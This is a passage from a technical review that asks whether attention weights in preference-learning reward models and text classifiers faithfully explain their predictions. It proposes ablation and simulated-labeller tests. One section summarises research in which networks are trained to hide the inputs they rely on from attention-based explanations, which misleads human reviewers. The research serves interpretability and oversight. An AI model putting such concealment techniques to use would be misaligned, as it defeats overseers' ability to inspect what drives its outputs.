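|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Maze | 100 or 1,000 | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 |
| Kim and colleagues | Locomotion | 100 or 500 | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 |
| Kim and colleagues | Robot arm (Robosuite) | 100 or 500 | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Maze | 100 | 17.30 | 9.42 | 41.08 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Locomotion | 100 | 69.47 | 66.88 | 83.00 |
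| Zhao and colleagues | Robot arm (Meta-World) | 100 | 63.29 | 62.44 | 62.34 |
| Gao and colleagues | Robot arm (Meta-World) | 100 | 45.2 | – | 34.4 |
| Gao and colleagues | Robot arm (Meta-World) | 200 | 42.5 | – | 39.0 |

In the maze, the Preference Transformer scores more than twice as high as either baseline, and Zhao and colleagues reproduced the advantage with fewer labels. Training on the task's true reward gave 58.79 in Kim and colleagues' experiments, so the Preference Transformer's 49.35 is a strong result. The locomotion results also hold up. On Meta-World, however, Gao and colleagues' MLP did better than the Preference Transformer on seven of the eight tasks with 100 labels and on six with 200, though many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The Preference Transformer never succeeded at sweeping an object, while the MLP succeeded 40% of the time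 with 100 labels. Gao and colleagues suggest that the Preference Transformer's greater complexity may be the reason.

Even where the Preference Transformer scores higher, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its weights. It differs from the MLP in its memory of earlier steps, its kind of network and its unequal weights, and from the LSTM in both network and weights. The network alone can make a large difference. On one of the large mazes, the LSTM scored 0 and the MLP 5.88, even though the LSTM has memory and the MLP has none. The Preference Transformer scored 19.63. Kim and colleagues report no run that kept their transformer and fixed every weight at 0.01.

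Their other results don't fill this gap. A hopping robot learned a double backflip with the Preference Transformer but not with Markovian rewards, which is evidence that memory of earlier steps helps. The authors also preferred the behaviour of robots trained with the Preference Transformer when they didn't know which predictor had trained each robot. The robots received only the rewards, so this result supports the rewards rather than the attention weights. The Preference Transformer's advantage in the maze remains when the labels come from a scripted teacher that weights every moment equally.

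It would help to train the predictor with the weights fixed at equal values. If the score stayed the same, the learned weights would be unnecessary for the policy results that seem to support them. A lower score would show only that learned weights help training, since equal weights can in principle give the same predictions.

Policy scores also measure the predicted rewards only roughly. When Kim and colleagues gave the policy the previous step's predicted reward as an extra input, the Preference Transformer's maze average fell from 49.35 to 37.79, although the predictor's design had not changed. Gao and colleagues avoid D4RL, the benchmark that supplies the maze and locomotion tasks, because Shin, Dragan and Brown had shown that agents can get high returns there even with incorrect rewards. One likely reason is that some of the locomotion datasets are half expert demonstrations, so an agent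 can do well just by staying close to them. On one such dataset for the walker, the MLP, the LSTM and the Preference Transformer all scored between 108 and 111. Good scores are therefore weak evidence that the rewards are correct, and even weaker evidence about the attention weights.

### Attention from a model that never saw a label

Mudit Verma and Katherine Metcalf take a different approach in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*. They take their attention weights from a world model, the transformer that learns to predict next states, and average them over its layers to get an importance $\alpha_t$ for every step of a clip. The preference predictor is a separate network that adds up its rewards with equal weights. An extra term in its loss pulls each reward towards a target:

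$$r_t^{\text{target}} = \alpha_t \sum_{t'} r_{t'}$$

If the rewards of a clip add up to 10 and a step has 0.3 of the attention, the step's target reward is 3. The method thus uses attention to set how a clip's total reward should be divided among its steps. Since attention is never negative, all targets in a clip have the same sign. If a robot stumbles in an otherwise good clip and attention peaks at the stumble, the extra term pushes the stumble's reward up, and training on the preference labels has to correct this.

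The world model learns from recorded behaviour without preference labels, so two labellers with opposite tastes would get the same attention weights for the same clip. Verma and Metcalf accept this, and write that they don't expect the attention to match a person's reward function. They treat it as a proxy for what people attend to. They conclude from psychological work on selective attention that people attend only to what they need for an evaluation. They then add their own hypothesis, that what people need is a summary of the clip and that the states which best predict the future provide one. But a labeller judging how gracefully a robot moves may have no need to predict where it will be next.

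The experiments don't test the hypothesis, because no people took part. A program labelled the clips by comparing their total hand-coded reward. With these labels, the method reached an average normalised success rate of 0.66 on six Meta-World tasks, against 0.56 for PEBBLE, the method it extends.

Unlike Kim and colleagues, Verma and Metcalf compared learned attention with uniform importance. They gave $\alpha_t$ the same value at every step, so each reward's target was the clip's average reward. This version did about as well as PEBBLE, or slightly better, and the attention-based version learned faster than both. So the attention contained something useful for training. It can't have been the labeller's focus, because the labeller was a program that added up rewards. Part of the benefit may come from knowledge of how the environment works, since another method of adding such knowledge also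 improved on PEBBLE, though by less.

Uniform targets are also a weak baseline, because they push all the rewards in a clip towards the same value. Shuffling the attention values among the steps would have given a better baseline, since it would show whether it matters which steps get the high values.

In another variant, Verma and Metcalf rescaled each clip's attention to run from 0 to 1 and then applied a softmax. Performance stayed about the same, which suggests that the exact sizes of the weights matter little. They describe this as amplifying the differences, but it makes the largest weight exactly $e$ (about 2.7) times the smallest, so attention that was already more uneven than this would become flatter.

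Their inspection of the attention weakens the case for the Preference Transformer's plots. They looked at a jump from a platform to a rope in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and found that the attention picked out the point of launch. They chose this manoeuvre deliberately, so there was less room to choose which event counted as critical than in the maze clips. But the model had learned nothing about anyone's preferences, so attention can evidently fall on sensible-looking moments just because they help to predict what happens next. A network might give a high weight to a robot's flip or sharp turn because the movement changes abruptly, whatever the labeller thought of it.

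Verma and Metcalf nevertheless call this kind of importance "a strong proxy for a state's contribution to a preference decision" in their abstract. They are more careful when they discuss limitations, where they say the method relies on the assumption that states important to the world model are also important to people. They add that different people might find different states important, and they leave a comparison with what people focus on to future work.

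### More curves, more matches

Zhao and colleagues make the stronger claim that attention in their model, PrefMMT, captures what influences human judgments. The model processes states and actions separately before combining them, so it gives three attention curves for each clip, one each for states, actions and the interaction between them. Their evidence is plots for four clips: a success and a failure at both navigating a large maze and closing a window.

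Some of the peaks resemble those of the Preference Transformer. In the failed maze clip, attention to actions rises sharply at step 53, when the robot flips, and stays high until step 84 while the robot struggles on the ground. In the successful clip, attention to states rises at step 23 as the robot turns towards the goal. The original peak is less likely to be an accident of one design, since a different network also peaks at a flip. But the maze labels are the same ones Kim and colleagues made, so the labellers and their instructions were also the same.

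PrefMMT's attention weights have a weaker link to its predictions. The model scores a clip by adding up the rewards, without multiplying any of them by an attention weight. Zhao and colleagues argue that this isn't really an equal sum because the attention inside the network shapes each reward, but that is true of any transformer that produces rewards. The vectors that the attention mixes also go through further processing before they become rewards.

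Having three curves also gives an interpreter more chances to find one that matches the clip. Zhao and colleagues use the state curve to explain the turn, the action curve to explain the flip, and the interaction curve to explain the window clips. In the successful window clip, the interaction curve rises when the arm starts reaching for the handle and again when it begins to push the window shut. In the failed clip, it rises over the first 32 steps, while the arm reaches for the handle, and then rises further when the arm swings about without making progress. They count both rises as evidence that the attention captures what people judge by. Together the two rises cover the whole clip, so it's hard to think of a curve that would have counted against the claim.

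Their ablations remove parts of the network rather than testing the attention weights directly. Removing either the separate processing of states and actions or the part that combines them lowers the maze average from 56.42 to about 38. Each removal takes away everything that part computes, so the drop can't be attributed to the attention weights alone. Zhao and colleagues also checked predictions on 50 new pairs from each of the four tasks where another method had trained a better policy. PrefMMT's predicted labels correlated more closely with the human labels than the other method's did. This is evidence that PrefMMT predicts human labels well, but a model can do that using information other than what the labeller judged by.

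### Weights can be useful without matching people

Language-model researchers also weight parts of a response by attention, and some claim only that this helps training. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a response, DPO calculates how much more likely the model has become to produce it than before training, then adds up the results to score the response. Huang and colleagues multiply each token's result by a weight before adding.

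The weights come from showing the original model both responses and asking it to name the better one with a single letter. Each response token's weight is the attention the model's last layer gives it when producing that letter, averaged over the attention heads and both orders of presentation. Unlike the Preference Transformer's weights, these can change when a response is compared with a different one.

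Huang and colleagues' formula reduces to direct preference optimization (DPO) when the weights are equal, so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of the weights, though training settings also differed. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, attention weights raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, from 49.02% to 60.77%. On Arena-Hard, a similar test, the win rate fell from 53.98% to 52.06%. So the evidence that the weights can be useful is good but mixed. It isn't evidence about what humans focused on, because GPT-4 or a reward model supplied the training preferences and another language model judged the results. Huang and colleagues also state that they do not assume attention is interpretable.

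One of their corrections shows how much a reading of weights can depend on what researchers already believe. The raw attention gave about 8% of its weight to the first token of a response, roughly thirty times an equal share. Huang and colleagues found in the data that opening tokens were usually unimportant, so they reset the first token's weight to the average. Restoring the peak made little difference. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose slightly, to 61.14%, and the other scores fell slightly. Kim and colleagues also relied on their own idea of importance when they accepted peaks in the maze plots that fell on events they considered important.

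Two other kinds of weights also beat DPO on AlpacaEval. When Huang and colleagues combined the attention of all layers, the same win rate was 54.84%. When they asked the model to divide each response into parts and rate each part's importance, it was 57.95%, and the Arena-Hard result rose to 61.41%, although this version trained for longer on a smaller set of examples. The best of the three kinds depended on the test, so better results aren't evidence of which weights, if any, mark the tokens that decided a preference.

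Gao and colleagues give an even clearer example. Their weights are highest where a clip most resembles an expert demonstration, so they would probably be low at the moments a labeller objected to. Applied to the maze, this rule would give a flip one of the lowest weights in the clip, because an expert robot stays on its feet. The weights multiply the rewards, as in the Preference Transformer. With 100 labels and one demonstration, the method averaged a 62% success rate over the eight Meta-World tasks, compared with 45% for the equal-weight MLP.

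## Experiments that change the weights and watch the prediction

A plot can show where a predictor puts its weight, but not whether the prediction would change if the weights were different. Testing that requires changing the weights, or the moments they apply to, and running the predictor again. Researchers devised most of these experiments in 2019, during a dispute over whether attention explains the decisions of text classifiers. Most of those classifiers were small recurrent networks, an older design than today's language models, so the results are partly of historical interest. But the classifiers have more in common with the Preference Transformer than one might expect.

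A typical classifier in the dispute had three parts. An LSTM read the text in both directions and produced a vector $h_t$ for each word, which could carry information about any other word. An attention layer gave each word a weight $\alpha_t$, with the weights summing to 1, and averaged the vectors. A final layer multiplied the average by a learned vector $\theta$ and turned the result into a probability. Leaving out a constant, a two-class prediction depended on

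$$\theta\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t=\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta\cdot h_t)$$

so each word contributed a single number, $\theta\cdot h_t$, multiplied by its weight. This is the Preference Transformer's score with $\theta\cdot h_t$ in place of the reward $r_t$.

### Rival weights for the same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested this on film reviews, news, tweets and hospital notes, and on two other tasks, answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

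"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when a word's input changes slightly. Leave-one-out is the change in the output when the word is deleted. The paper compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. For the LSTM classifiers, the average τ ranged across datasets and classes from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and leave-one-out. On IMDb film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, so the two rankings agreed on just over two thirds of the pairs.

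Most words in a long text hardly matter, and their ranking is mostly noise, which could lower τ even if attention picked out the important words perfectly. Jain and Wallace concede this, but they point out that the same noise should affect the other measures, and gradients and leave-one-out still agreed with each other more than either did with attention, by 0.2 or more on average. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the τ between attention and gradients on IMDb rose to about 0.65. They suspect that the LSTM reduces agreement because it lets every word influence every vector.

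To test whether different weights change the prediction, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights of each text 100 times while keeping the vectors fixed. For one negative film review, where the original weights highlighted "waste", the median change in the output was 0.006. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In the film review, the search moved the weight to "was", and the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. They measured the difference between the two sets of weights by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts the divergence came close to the maximum, but the notes of patients with diabetes were an exception. They think a few words in these notes reveal the diagnosis, so the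 prediction changes when the weight moves off those words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to how Jain and Wallace searched for alternative attention weights. An average IMDb review has 179 words, so unsurprisingly some other set of 179 weights gives the same output. Jain and Wallace also searched separately for each text, without requiring a trained network to produce the weights they found. They had acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention could be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

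They proposed four tests of their own, all on two-class tasks. They first trained the classifiers with every attention weight fixed at the same value. On two news datasets, this lowered F1, an accuracy score with a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01. They dropped those datasets, on the principle that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". If a classifier does as well with uniform weights, the fact that shuffling its weights makes little difference is not evidence against attention in general.

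They then trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting point, or seed. On short sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset), the weights varied surprisingly little. On notes about patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely, perhaps because such notes have no particular word to give most of the weight to. Jain and Wallace's rival weights for those patients were therefore less remarkable than they had seemed.

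For the other two tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained a single adversarial network for a whole dataset, with a loss that favored matching the original predictions while keeping its weights far from the originals. They then transplanted weights into an MLP that processes each word separately, to test whether they would help a network that can't use context. The table gives F1 scores for an adversary whose weights were, on average, between 0.58 and 0.65 from the originals.

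| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | IMDb | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, its own learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.831 |
| LSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.879 | 0.822 |
| LSTM, adversarial weights | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.905 | 0.815 |
| MLP, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| MLP, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| MLP, weights from the ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
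| MLP, weights from the adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

On three of the four datasets, the adversarial LSTM predicted about as well as the original, so a single network can produce alternative weights for every text. On Diabetes, changing the weights this much lowered the score, but an adversary whose weights differed less from the original's, at a distance of 0.41, matched the original's score.

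The MLP did better with the ordinary LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. It did much worse with the adversarial LSTM's weights, except on Anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention learns something real about which words matter. That seems right, but the weights could still be unfaithful. On IMDb, the adversarial LSTM classified reviews as well as the original, yet the MLP did worse with its weights. The adversarial model must therefore have used information that its LSTM had spread among its vectors. The ordinary LSTM may do some of this too, and the transplant test can't rule it out.

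### Removing weights until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of what the encoder had mixed into them. Their networks sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran the final layer again.

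Removing the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. On one dataset, removing the highest weight flipped the decision when removing the random one didn't in 8.7% of cases, and the reverse happened in 1.3%. But on each of the four datasets, the decision stayed the same after either removal in at least 84% of cases. This doesn't necessarily mean the weights are wrong, since a question about sport may contain several sentences that are each enough to reveal its topic.

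Serrano and Smith therefore removed weights cumulatively, from the highest down, until the decision changed. They compared this order with a random one and with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. A good ranking should flip the decision after few removals. The attention order often flipped it sooner than the random order, but the gradient order was usually faster still. For every network with an encoder, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order. They often had to remove a large share of the vectors, including many with tiny weights, before the decision flipped.

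The encoder made a large difference here as well. Decisions flipped much later with a recurrent encoder than with a convolutional one, which lets each word draw only on its near neighbours. Without an encoder, they flipped even sooner, and attention ranked the words about as well as the gradient did, or better. The encoder probably matters because a recurrent one copies a word's information into many other vectors, so zeroing the weight at that word's position doesn't remove the information.

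### Networks trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how far this copying can go. They chose a set $I$ of words that the network needed for its task and added a penalty to the loss for giving those words attention:

$$-\lambda\log\left(1-\sum_{t\in I}\alpha_t\right)$$

The penalty is zero when the words get no weight and grows without limit as they approach all of it.

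One task was to label biographies as male or female, and the labels depended entirely on the pronouns. With the pronouns removed, an LSTM classifier reached only 63.3% accuracy. Ordinary training gave the network 100% accuracy, with 96.8% of the attention on pronouns. Training with the penalty also gave 100%, but the pronouns got less than a millionth of one percent of the attention. When Pruthi and colleagues then set the pronouns' weights to exactly zero, the network still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly, because the LSTM had passed the information to neighbouring vectors. A network without an encoder fell to about 50%, because it had relied on making the pronouns' vectors so large that a tiny weight was enough.

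They also showed three graduate students biographies with highlights based on the attention of a network that told physicians from surgeons partly by gender. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when the attention was ordinary and none when it was manipulated. Yet they rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones, at 2.67 versus 3.00 on a four-point scale.

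Nobody trains a preference predictor to hide what it uses, so this result doesn't show that ordinary weights mislead. Pruthi and colleagues argue that the meaning of the weights depends on the training objective, which a reader of the plot would have to know. Their method also didn't always preserve accuracy. In a sentiment task with irrelevant sentences added, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61% when they trained it to move attention off the review, although BERT's hardly changed. But ordinary features of a network let it use inputs that get little attention. A preference predictor can also pass information about a flip to later moments, or combine a small weight with a large negative reward, and the usual loss doesn't discourage either.

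### Plausible weights and effects in the wrong direction

The students' mistake is an example of plausible weights that are not faithful. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) also found such weights in networks trained with the opposite aim. The networks predicted one party's sentiment towards another, and annotators had marked the words that expressed it. The researchers added a term to the loss that pulled the network's attention towards those words.

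One test of faithfulness was to mask each word in turn and find the one whose loss most reduced the network's confidence. The score was the total attention weight on the words ranked above it by attention, so lower is better, and random attention would score about 0.5. On a dataset about parties helping or harming each other, where annotators marked fewer than two words on average, ordinary attention scored 0.78 in correctly classified cases, which is worse than random. Training on the annotations lowered the score to 0.10.

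On MPQA, a news dataset with longer annotations, the same training raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.7%. Crowd workers judged the trained weights a sensible explanation 93.3% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the untrained weights. But a reader of the trained weights would still have to go through 0.688 of the total weight before reaching the most influential word. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the longer annotations contained words the network didn't need. Human approval was therefore a poor guide to what drove the prediction, even after the network had learned to attend to words people had marked. The same could happen to a preference predictor trained on gaze or marked moments.

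Readers can also mistake the direction of an effect, because a highlighted moment may have counted against the prediction but been outweighed by other moments. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) remove the part of the input with the largest explanation weight. If that weight is positive, confidence in the original prediction should fall, and they count a violation if it rises instead.

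Raw attention failed in 31% of cases on Yelp reviews, 28% on news topics and 40% on questions about images. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, reduced the failures to 2%, 3% and 6%. Attention weights can't be negative, so a defender of attention could argue that they were never meant to show direction. Kim and colleagues, for instance, show the reward curve next to the weight curve. But anyone who concludes from the weights alone that the predictor rejected a clip because of the highlighted moment is assuming a direction, and that assumption was often wrong on these datasets.

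### Where the dispute stands

Several results suggest using gradients or deletion directly. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue that a developer who wants to know which inputs mattered should use saliency methods, which were designed for this. Most of these methods follow the whole computation from input to output, whereas attention describes one point in it, where the vectors may already contain information from elsewhere. Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the input changed slightly, from saliency, which is how much the input actually contributed. A gradient gives sensitivity, and multiplying it by the input estimates saliency. Because the gradient can be close to zero once a network is confident, integrated gradients refine the estimate by averaging gradients along a path from a neutral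 baseline to the real input.

Deleting part of an input can make it unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is strange rather than because something important is missing. Some saliency methods are unreliable, and separate importance scores cannot fully describe how inputs act together.

Bastings and Filippova also report Vashishth and colleagues' objection that the dispute concentrated on classifying single texts, where attention matters least. Random weights barely affect such classifiers, whereas uniform weights badly damage machine translation. Pruthi and colleagues likewise found that uniform weights lowered their English-to-German translation score from 24.4 to 18.5. But their model still scored 23.7 under the milder penalty when its attention avoided the matching source words, so attention can be useful for a task without pointing where a reader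 would expect. Even in translation, Ding and colleagues found that saliency methods matched words across languages better than attention did.

*On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey and Vashisht, 2022) studied tasks in which a single small part of the input determines the answer, the case most like a flip in a clip. It showed that a network can be accurate while its attention fails to identify the relevant part, and that training does produce such networks. Training methods that encourage sparse attention helped.

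The newest work mostly treats attention as a source of hypotheses. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes attention plots as correlational and calls for ablation before causal conclusions are drawn. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports attention weights in language models told not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was nearly the same when the model failed (0.011) as when it succeeded (0.012), and attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The paper calls attention a routing signal rather than a direct indicator of which information the model uses.

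The results of the 2019 papers conflict less than their titles do. Both sides found that rival weights exist and that ordinary weights contain some information about importance. Their remaining disagreement is largely about what should count as an explanation. Any one of several accounts is acceptable if an explanation only has to be plausible, but not if it has to identify what caused the output. Kim and colleagues' claim to have captured the critical events is a causal claim, so it has to meet the stricter standard.

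### What carries over to preference predictors

Attention did best in networks that processed each word separately before averaging. The preference attention layer also takes a weighted average, but it averages rewards computed from vectors that already combine information from different moments. In this respect the Preference Transformer is closer to the LSTM classifiers, although its first layer passes information only from earlier moments to later ones.

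Two other features of the Preference Transformer suggest caution about its attention weights. It scores each clip separately, as a classifier scores a single text, and in that setting networks often did nearly as well without learned attention. It also learns from very few labels, between 100 and 1,000 labelled pairs in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Zhong and colleagues' ordinary attention was worse than random on a dataset with roughly 700 training examples of helping or harming (and about 2,300 of neither). In clips where little happens, attention may peak almost anywhere, as it did in the notes of patients without diabetes.

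The Preference Transformer is easier to test in one respect, because one can change the weights in its preference attention layer while holding everything else in the network constant. The layer computes rewards and weights separately from the same vectors, so replacing the weights leaves every reward unchanged. This makes it an exception to the premise of an argument by Grimsley and colleagues, cited by Bastings and Filippova, that attention can't be a causal explanation because nobody can change it in isolation.

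The effect of Serrano and Smith's removal can even be written down exactly. Setting the weight of step $t$ to zero and rescaling the others gives a new score $S'$, and

$$S-S'=\frac{w_t\,(r_t-S)}{1-w_t}$$

In the earlier four-step clip, predictor A gave the flip a weight of 0.6 and a reward of −2, and the clip's score was −1. The formula gives 0.6 × (−1)/0.4 = −1.5 for the flip, so removing its weight raises the score from −1 to 0.5. The sign of $r_t-S$ gives the direction of a moment's effect, which Liu and colleagues found missing from raw attention. Their product of weight and gradient would be $w_t r_t$ here, and its sign depends on the arbitrary zero point of the rewards.

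All of this describes only the last layer. Finding out which of the robot's movements matter to the prediction requires changing the recorded movements.

### A test for a preference predictor

A reasonable test would start by retraining the same transformer with every weight fixed at 0.01, a run that Kim and colleagues did not report. The two versions should be compared on labels that neither has trained on. If the uniform version predicts them equally well, treating the peaks as the moments people judged by would need some other justification. If it predicts them less well, that still wouldn't show that the peaks mark those moments, just as a lower policy score wouldn't, since learned weights may only make training easier. With 50 held-out pairs, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, so a small difference would mean little.

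The next step is to permute the weights of the trained predictor within each clip, keep the rewards, and record how far the predicted probability moves. Over all permutations, a clip's average score is the plain average of its rewards. For predictor A, that average is 0, compared with a score of −1 under the learned weights. If the other clip scores 0.5, its lead shrinks from 1.5 to 0.5, and its probability of being preferred falls from 0.82 to 0.62. A large change like this would show that the prediction depends on which moments get the weight. If the probability hardly moves, the weights have little influence on the prediction. This happens when rewards barely vary within a clip, and the weight plot can then have any shape with little effect on the score.

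Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies to permutation, because the network might never produce the permuted weights. So the test should also change the input. Consecutive steps are 0.03 seconds apart and nearly identical, so removing one would lose almost no information. It makes more sense to replace windows of ten steps, for example with a smooth transition between the states on either side, and then recompute all the rewards and weights. The replaced windows should include the ones with the highest weights, the ones with the lowest, and some chosen at random.

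If replacing high-weight windows changes the prediction much more than replacing the others, the peaks mark movements that the predictor uses. If replacing low-weight windows changes it just as much, the plot misses part of what drives the score. The most informative result would be a peak at step 60 that remains when the movement there is replaced but disappears when the movement at step 40 is replaced, because the peak would then be a delayed response to the earlier movement. Since any replacement may differ from the movements the network was trained on, it's best to try several kinds, as Liu and colleagues did, and trust only results that hold for all of them.

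Replacing one window at a time can miss effects that windows share, as with the robot that flips twice. Shapley values account for this by adding the windows in every possible order and averaging the change each one makes. If either flip alone lowers the score by 1 and the second lowers it no further, each gets −0.5. A 100-step clip has ten windows and so $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations, few enough to run them all.

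Researchers can then add up the weights and the gradient-times-input scores over each window, and compare the weights with those scores and with the Shapley values. As in Jain and Wallace's study, the agreement between the two methods gives a standard for judging the weights. If the methods agree with each other but not with the weights, the weights are a poor guide to what the predictor uses. The methods might instead agree with $w_t(r_t-S)$, in which case researchers should plot that quantity in place of the weights. If the methods disagree with each other, the comparison can't settle anything about attention.

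Finally, researchers should repeat these experiments with several seeds, perhaps eight, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did. If the networks predict equally well but their attention peaks at different moments, each set of weights could still be faithful to its own network, but a plot from one of them couldn't represent what predictors in general learn from these labels. Even stable peaks could come from a bias that all the runs share, so a stricter test is to train an adversarial network to match the predictions while placing its peaks elsewhere. This would show whether the real network can learn one of the rival predictors that are possible in theory.

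These experiments test only the link from the weights to the prediction. The labeller takes no part in them, so a predictor could pass every test even if it had learned to mark down standstills when the labeller was objecting to flips.

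## Tests with simulated labellers whose decisive moments are known

Nobody knows for certain which moments decided a person's label, so researchers can't check a predictor's attention weights against those moments. They can instead write a program that labels by a rule based on chosen moments, train the predictor on those labels alone, and measure how well its weights pick out the chosen moments.

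Under a simple rule for the maze robot, the simulated labeller would reject a clip with a flip and choose at random when both clips or neither contain one. A program can mark the flipped steps from the simulator's records. These steps are the decisive moments by construction, and the predictor never receives the marks.

The usual score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen decisive step has a higher weight than a randomly chosen other step. It is 1 when every decisive step outranks every other step, and 0.5 when the ranking is random. If the rule gives moments different degrees of importance, a rank correlation such as Kendall's τ measures how closely the weights follow that order.

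Both scores use only the order of the weights, so they can mislead. Suppose a flip lasts ten of 100 steps, and the predictor puts 0.4 of the weight on one flipped step but ranks the other nine no better than chance. A plot of the weights would show a large spike in the right place, but the AUC would be only 0.55. The total weight on the decisive steps is therefore worth reporting too. In this example it is about 0.45, compared with 0.10 for equal weights.

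### Recovering hidden rewards from totals

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, ran a test of this kind on rewards rather than attention weights. In multiple-instance learning, a model learns from labelled collections, called bags, whose items have no labels. Here a bag is a complete run of an agent, an item is one step, and the label is the run's return (the sum of its rewards). The model has to infer each step's reward from the returns of many runs.

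A program calculated the returns for five tasks. In each, the reward depends on something that the agent's current state doesn't reveal.

| Task | What earns reward | What the current state leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | Each step in a treasure zone: −1 during the first 50 steps, +1 afterwards | How much time has passed |
| Moving | +1 for each step in a treasure zone that slides left and right | Where the zone is |
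| Key | +1 for each step in the treasure zone, but only after a visit to a key zone | Whether the agent has the key |
| Charger | The agent's charge (0 to 1) for each step in the treasure zone | How long the agent has charged |
| Lunar Lander | Standing on a landing pad for 50 steps, then taking off and hovering | How long the lander has stood on the pad |

The first four tasks take place on a flat square, with runs of 100 steps. Early and colleagues assembled 5,000 runs for each task and balanced the mix. In the Key task, for example, about half the runs reached the treasure with the key.

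They compared four networks. One has no memory and gives each step a reward from that step alone. The other three are LSTMs with a memory of just two numbers. One LSTM predicts only the total, and Early and colleagues derived its step rewards afterwards from how much the predicted total changed at each step. Another gives every step a reward and adds them up. The last does the same but also passes the current step directly to the part that computes the reward, so the memory only has to hold the past. These are the mean squared errors for the Key task on runs outside the training data:

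| Network | Error in the total | Error in the step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| LSTM that predicts the total | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| LSTM that adds up step rewards | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| The same, with direct access to the current step | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The last network recovered the hidden rewards well, with a typical error of about 0.03 on rewards that are either 0 or 1. But the network that predicted the totals most accurately had step rewards about as wrong as those of the network without memory, which could hardly predict the totals at all. Accurate prediction of labels on whole runs is therefore poor evidence that a model has divided the credit correctly.

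Lunar Lander was harder. Early and colleagues trained each network ten times, and a large share of the runs got stuck at a poor solution. Many of the stuck networks gave steps negative rewards, although the task has none, and made up for them with positive rewards that were too large. The published errors cover only the five networks with the most accurate step rewards. Someone modelling a person's judgement couldn't select networks this way, because the true step rewards would be unknown. (Poor predictions of the total would have exposed most of the stuck ones.)

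Early and colleagues also trained agents on the recovered rewards. In Timer and Lunar Lander, agents trained with the best network earned more true reward than agents trained on the true reward. This is probably because the network's memory was easier to learn from than the true hidden information, and because some errors in its rewards happened to help. This is another reason not to judge recovered rewards by how well an agent behaves.

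The researchers imitated unreliable labellers by swapping labels between runs in the four smaller tasks. Except with the Timer rewards, at least 30% of the labels had to be wrong before the best network did as badly as the network without memory, which had clean labels. This is reassuring, but the comparison isn't demanding because the network without memory can't solve these tasks. Random swaps are also easier to average out than the consistent errors people may make, such as overlooking every brief stumble.

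These results concern rewards and memory, and the networks had no attention weights to test. The labels were also far more informative than preferences, because each one gave an exact total. Early and colleagues note this difference and leave preference labels to later work. Kim and colleagues then adapted the best of these networks to preference labels and used it as the LSTM they compared with the Preference Transformer. Its poor policy scores in the large mazes don't measure recovery, but they give no reason to assume that success with totals carries over to preferences.

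### When "the decisive moment" has two answers

Even when the labeller's rule is known, it may not be obvious which moment the weights should pick out. Suppose an agent in the Key task collects the key and later spends 40 steps in the treasure zone, for a return of 40. A simulated labeller prefers this run to one with a return of 30.

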